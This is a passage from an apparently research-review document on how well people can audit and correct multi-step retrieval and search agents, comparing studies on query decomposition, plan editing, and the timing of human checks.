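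DecoVal splits a long query into blocks and gives each block a sub-question in plain English. The model that writes the sub-question doesn't see that block's code, so a mismatch between the two can reveal an error. Suppose a query should find orders that are small compared with the average order for the same part, but instead uses the average for all parts. This error is easy to miss in a long query, but DecoVal would show a sub-question about the threshold for a given part beside code that has no place to enter a part.

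Twenty students who knew SQL each judged one whole query and one that DecoVal had split into blocks. They caught the error in 4 of 11 cases with whole queries and 10 of 11 with DecoVal. In nine of those ten DecoVal cases, they pointed to the faulty block or one that used its result. They accepted all the correct queries either way.

This effect is much larger than in any of the other studies, but the 22 judgments covered only four faulty queries. People also took longer on faulty queries with DecoVal, with a median of 931 seconds compared with 486 without it, probably in part because they kept checking blocks after finding the error.

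Search queries will probably help less. DecoVal's blocks add up to exactly the original query, and that query fully determines what the database does, so checking every block checks everything. A search query doesn't show how the engine ranks pages or how the model processes them. The students could also read the code, which makes them more like developers than ordinary users.

DecoVal also shows people both what each step is supposed to do and what it actually does, while a query trace usually shows only what it does. The agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* must give a reason for every search, which comes closer to showing both. But the same model writes the reason and the query, so both could contain the same mistake.

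### Can people tell which steps mattered?

To audit a record, people also need to tell which parts influenced the rest. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this with reasoning text in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took two models' reasoning about school maths problems, removed one sentence, and had the same model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

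They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four options in 50 such cases. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice was right in only 40% of cases. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen3's. People who took longer were no more accurate.

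One example shows why the task is so hard. In a problem that says James runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to plan its next move instead of stating the distance. The earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres is a natural choice, but removing it makes little difference because the figure is still in the problem.

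The test measures what influenced the next sentence, which may not be what determined the answer. People could fail it and still understand the calculation.

The links between searches should be easier to follow, because a person can look for a query's names in the earlier results. But people could make a similar mistake there. As with Linda Lingle, a matching name doesn't prove that the agent took it from the page.

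### The main experiments compared

The studies differ too much to combine into one estimate. The last column gives the accuracy of people's judgments unless it says otherwise.

| Study | What people saw | Who took part | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | An answer, with or without sub-questions | 50 people recruited online | 58.2% without, 56.6% with |
| Xie and colleagues | An answer, with or without sub-questions and sub-answers | The same 50 people | 58.2% without, 63.5% with |
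| Lamm and colleagues | An answer and its source, with or without highlighted links to the question | 237 untrained raters in these two groups | 67.5% without, 70.2% with |
| Zhang, Hwang and Nam | An agent's trajectory with page links or with interactive evidence pages | 14 people, mostly familiar with AI chatbots | 75.0% and 82.1% right answers submitted; not significant |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | An agent's record, with or without a linked checklist | 12 technology company employees | 72.9% without, 77.1% with; no meaningful difference |
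| Palod and colleagues | An answer, with or without the model's reasoning | 50 high school graduates in these two groups | 53.8% without, 60.4% with; no change on wrong answers |
| Zhang, Roy and Yang | A database query, whole or in blocks with sub-questions | 20 students who knew SQL | 59% whole, 94% in blocks |
| Lim and colleagues | Reasoning in six formats | 50 people | Plain steps better than plans or sub-problems for finding errors |
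| Levy and colleagues | Reasoning text with four candidate sentences | 80 university graduates | 29% found the influential sentence; guessing gives 25% |

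## Can people correct a system by changing its queries?

A person can correct GoldEn Retriever partway through a question by rewriting one of its queries. The search engine receives only the query's text, so it handles a person's query like a generated one, and the rest of the system works from the pages it returns. The person doesn't have to retrain the model or understand its internal numbers.

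### One edit, followed through

Take the question about how many citizens live in the city that Yau Ma Tei North belongs to, for which the second query named a district instead of the city. Suppose a person replaces "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong" with "Hong Kong":

1. The first search stays as it was. Its query was fine, so the system keeps the five pages it returned.
2. The search engine runs the new query. Its bonus for matching titles should put Hong Kong's own page at or near the top.
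3. The system joins the five new pages to the first five, and the pages from the old second query drop out.
4. The reading model goes through all ten pages with the original question and picks an answer. If the search worked, it can now find Hong Kong's population.

The edit doesn't guarantee the right answer. The reading model still receives the first five pages, where the generator found the district's name. If one of them gives the district's population, the reading model could still choose that number. If the old results already included Hong Kong's page, the edit may change very little.

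This repair is also unusually easy because the faulty query already contains the right name and the mistake comes at the last hop. If a person edits the first query instead, the second generator receives different pages and writes a new query, which may also need correcting.

Systems that search with vectors have no query text to edit, but people could still correct some of them. Xiong and colleagues' system computes each new vector from the question and the passages found so far, so a person could replace a wrong passage with the right one and let the system continue. The person would have to find the right passage first, whereas after a query is edited, the search engine searches for it.

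With newer agents, changing the query may not be enough to correct the search. An agent that has written "I need the population of Yau Tsim Mong" keeps that sentence in its context and could search for the district again at the next step. If the search engine also receives the agent's reasoning, as in AgentIR, the person would have to edit that too.

### How much could better queries help?

Answers clearly improved when Qi and colleagues replaced the generated queries with oracle queries, but nobody in that test had to notice a bad query or think of a better one.

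Better queries can't fix every failure. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) predicts that searching again at a faulty hop should help if the system never retrieved the needed passage, but should do almost nothing if it retrieved the passage and the passage didn't contain the needed fact. The paper uses a program to decide where to search again, so it doesn't test human editors.

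No published study seems to have let people edit a multi-step retrieval system's queries and compared the resulting answers with those from the unedited queries. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people split questions for a model or edited an agent's plan.

### Sub-questions written by people

People can write usable sub-questions in large numbers. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) collected more than 83,000 questions that crowd workers had broken into steps, and showed in *BREAK It Down* that such steps could improve answers to HotpotQA questions.

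Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, tested whether human-written sub-questions could correct a model's errors. They took 50 random questions from each of eight datasets covering reading comprehension, arithmetic, science and general reasoning. They wrote the sub-questions themselves and had GPT-3 answer them in order, with a calculator for the arithmetic. They also tested versions of RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on six of the datasets. When they checked the answers by hand, they found that the sub-questions had corrected more than 60% of the errors the models made on the original questions.

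That figure counts repairs but not new mistakes, and the overall gain on HotpotQA was much smaller. The number of exactly correct answers, out of 50, rose from 35 to 38 for GPT-3 and from 13 to 21 for RoBERTa. GPT-3's F1 gain on HotpotQA was 6.6 points, the smallest of the eight gains. The largest was 51 points on MathQA, a set of maths problems.

The writers had a big advantage on MathQA because they built their sub-questions from the solution formula that comes with each problem. Patel and colleagues don't say whether the writers looked at the answers to the other questions, though the datasets include them. The models also didn't search, and for HotpotQA they received the paragraphs they needed.

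An answer can be counted as wrong even when the sub-questions are clear. In one failure, the original question asked for the birth date of one of the founders of the Congo Reform Association. The first sub-question asked who founded it, and GPT-3 named Henry Grattan Guinness, who was a founder. The second asked when that person was born, and GPT-3 answered 1861. The dataset expected the birth date of another founder, Roger Casement, so the answer was counted as wrong.

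In 2022, people were much better than GPT-3 at writing sub-questions. When GPT-3 wrote them for HotpotQA, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 32.68 to 14.12. That gap is mainly of historical interest, since today's agents routinely plan their own searches. The researchers also wrote sub-questions for every item from scratch, which is a different task from working out what to change in a failed run.

### Where people struggle

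Researchers who study language models are probably better than most people at splitting questions. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested 40 people recruited online and excluded one whose answers made no sense. The questions came from 2WikiMHQA, and participants received the paragraphs they needed.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Average time per question (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
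| Answer a multi-step question | 80.2 | 97.2 |
| Split a multi-step question into simple ones | 78.2 | 20.2 |
| Answer a simple question | 84.1 | 138.8 |
| Combine the answers to simple questions | 97.3 | 9.2 |
| Say whether a question is simple or multi-step | 67.9 | 11.0 |

People were excellent at combining answers they already had. They were much worse at recognising that a question needed several steps, even though they did this task last, after seeing many examples of both kinds of question. Guessing would have scored 50% on this task.

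Missing searches are a problem for query editing because they are harder to spot than wrong ones. Suppose a system searches only for "Yau Ma Tei North population". A person who doesn't realise that the question has two steps may see nothing to correct.

The result for splitting questions is less worrying than it looks because the most common error was to leave out the final step that combines the answers, especially when that step was obvious. For example, someone might ask when each of two bands formed but not which date was earlier. A search system could still find both dates, so this omission wouldn't harm its queries.

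People also sometimes answered the wrong question, such as "who" instead of "when", or mixed up people with similar names. An editor who mixes up two people could replace a correct query with a wrong one.

### Interfaces for editing plans and searches

People have to see a query before they can change it. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of research agents. One said of OpenAI's agent, "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading". Another sometimes noticed an agent going in the wrong direction but couldn't correct it. Pan and colleagues built a system that lets people interrupt the agent at any point and redirect it.

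*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes a plan as a list of steps. If a step produces search queries, they appear as separate items that the user can change or delete. The user can also correct the list of papers that a search returns, then have the agent rerun the later steps.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat), but ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. In Cocoa, they spent 15.2% of the session correcting or completing the agent's work, compared with 3.1% in the chat, and they spent less time just reading its output.

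People used the editing tools and felt more in control. We don't know whether they got better results, because they worked on open questions from their own research, so Feng and colleagues had no right answers to score the results against.

Benchmark scores can be misleading about whether people can correct a system. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an agent that people can pause, redirect by editing its plan, and restart. The paper reports leading results on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, but the agent was working alone. *IDRBench* (2026) proposes a more suitable test, which compares runs with and without interaction and measures how well the report fits the task and how many resources the interaction uses.

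### Does stepping in improve the result?

The largest reported gain comes from simulated users. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent working alone completed 30.3% of 162 GAIA tasks. It completed 42.6% when a stronger language model played the user. With a simulated user that was no stronger than the agent but had notes that included a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9%.

This result overstates the effect of good steering even within the simulation. In 18% of tasks, the agent failed to give a final answer, so the simulated user with the notes gave one instead. Real users rarely have a plan that leads to the answer. However, they can step in whenever they like, while the simulated users responded only when asked.

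Real users of the same agent did much worse in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but even the three people who noticed that the ticket price in the aquarium task was an estimate didn't reach the right answer.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran the best controlled test of editing. They had 248 people oversee an agent on six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows the percentage of correct results for all six tasks and for three of them:

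| What people could change | All tasks | Faulty plan | Good plan | Good plan, agent often chose the wrong trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 0 | 95 | 6 |
| The actions | 53 | 0 | 89 | 23 |
| The plan | 47 | 10 | 75 | 3 |
| Both | 56 | 13 | 82 | 22 |

The overall differences were not significant. Editing a faulty plan helped, but most people still failed to repair it. In the task with a good plan, editing made the results significantly worse. Correcting the actions clearly helped in only one task, where the agent tended to choose a trip that didn't match the request. People who could intervene also reported a higher mental load.

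These tasks didn't involve multi-step retrieval, but the same trade-off applies to queries. Let p be the share of questions that a system answers correctly by itself, r the share of its wrong answers that people repair, and d the share of its right answers that they spoil. Editing changes the system's accuracy by

(1 − p) · r − p · d

If a system is right 80% of the time, editing every run improves overall accuracy only if people fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they spoil right ones. As systems improve, editing every run becomes harder to justify, and it matters more that people can tell which runs need correcting.

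### During the run or afterwards?

Correcting an early mistake during a run can save a lot of work. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step run has only about a 35% chance of containing no mistakes. A person who checks only at the end may have to find the first mistake and redo everything after it.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how 48 people corrected simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. People checked the work either at chosen points during the run or only at the end. When they found a mistake, they marked the first wrong step and the agent redid the work from there.

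Checking during the run cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. It cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checks during the run.

Query editing would probably save less time, because people in this experiment only had to mark the wrong step, while someone editing a query also has to think of a better one. The agent made a mistake in six of each person's seven trials. With a more reliable system, people would more often spend time checking trials that had no mistake.

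Checking during a run also takes people away from other work. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. One of the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that if checking every step were necessary, "I'd rather do it myself".

GoldEn Retriever makes only two searches, so a person can check them afterwards and have little work to redo. An early check is more valuable for an agent that makes dozens of searches. In the run that ended with the Himalayan monal, a person who questioned the choice of Uttarakhand early could have prevented many useless searches, but they would have had to do so before seeing most of the evidence against it.

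Later corrections take less work when the system saves each step. One researcher who used Cocoa for a week kept a list of papers from an earlier search and improved only the step after it. In the *Magentic-UI* user study, four of the 12 participants wanted to be able to change a completed step and rerun the agent from there.

The correction still has to be good, since the repairs from *SearchAuditor*'s single-pass audit did worse than starting again.
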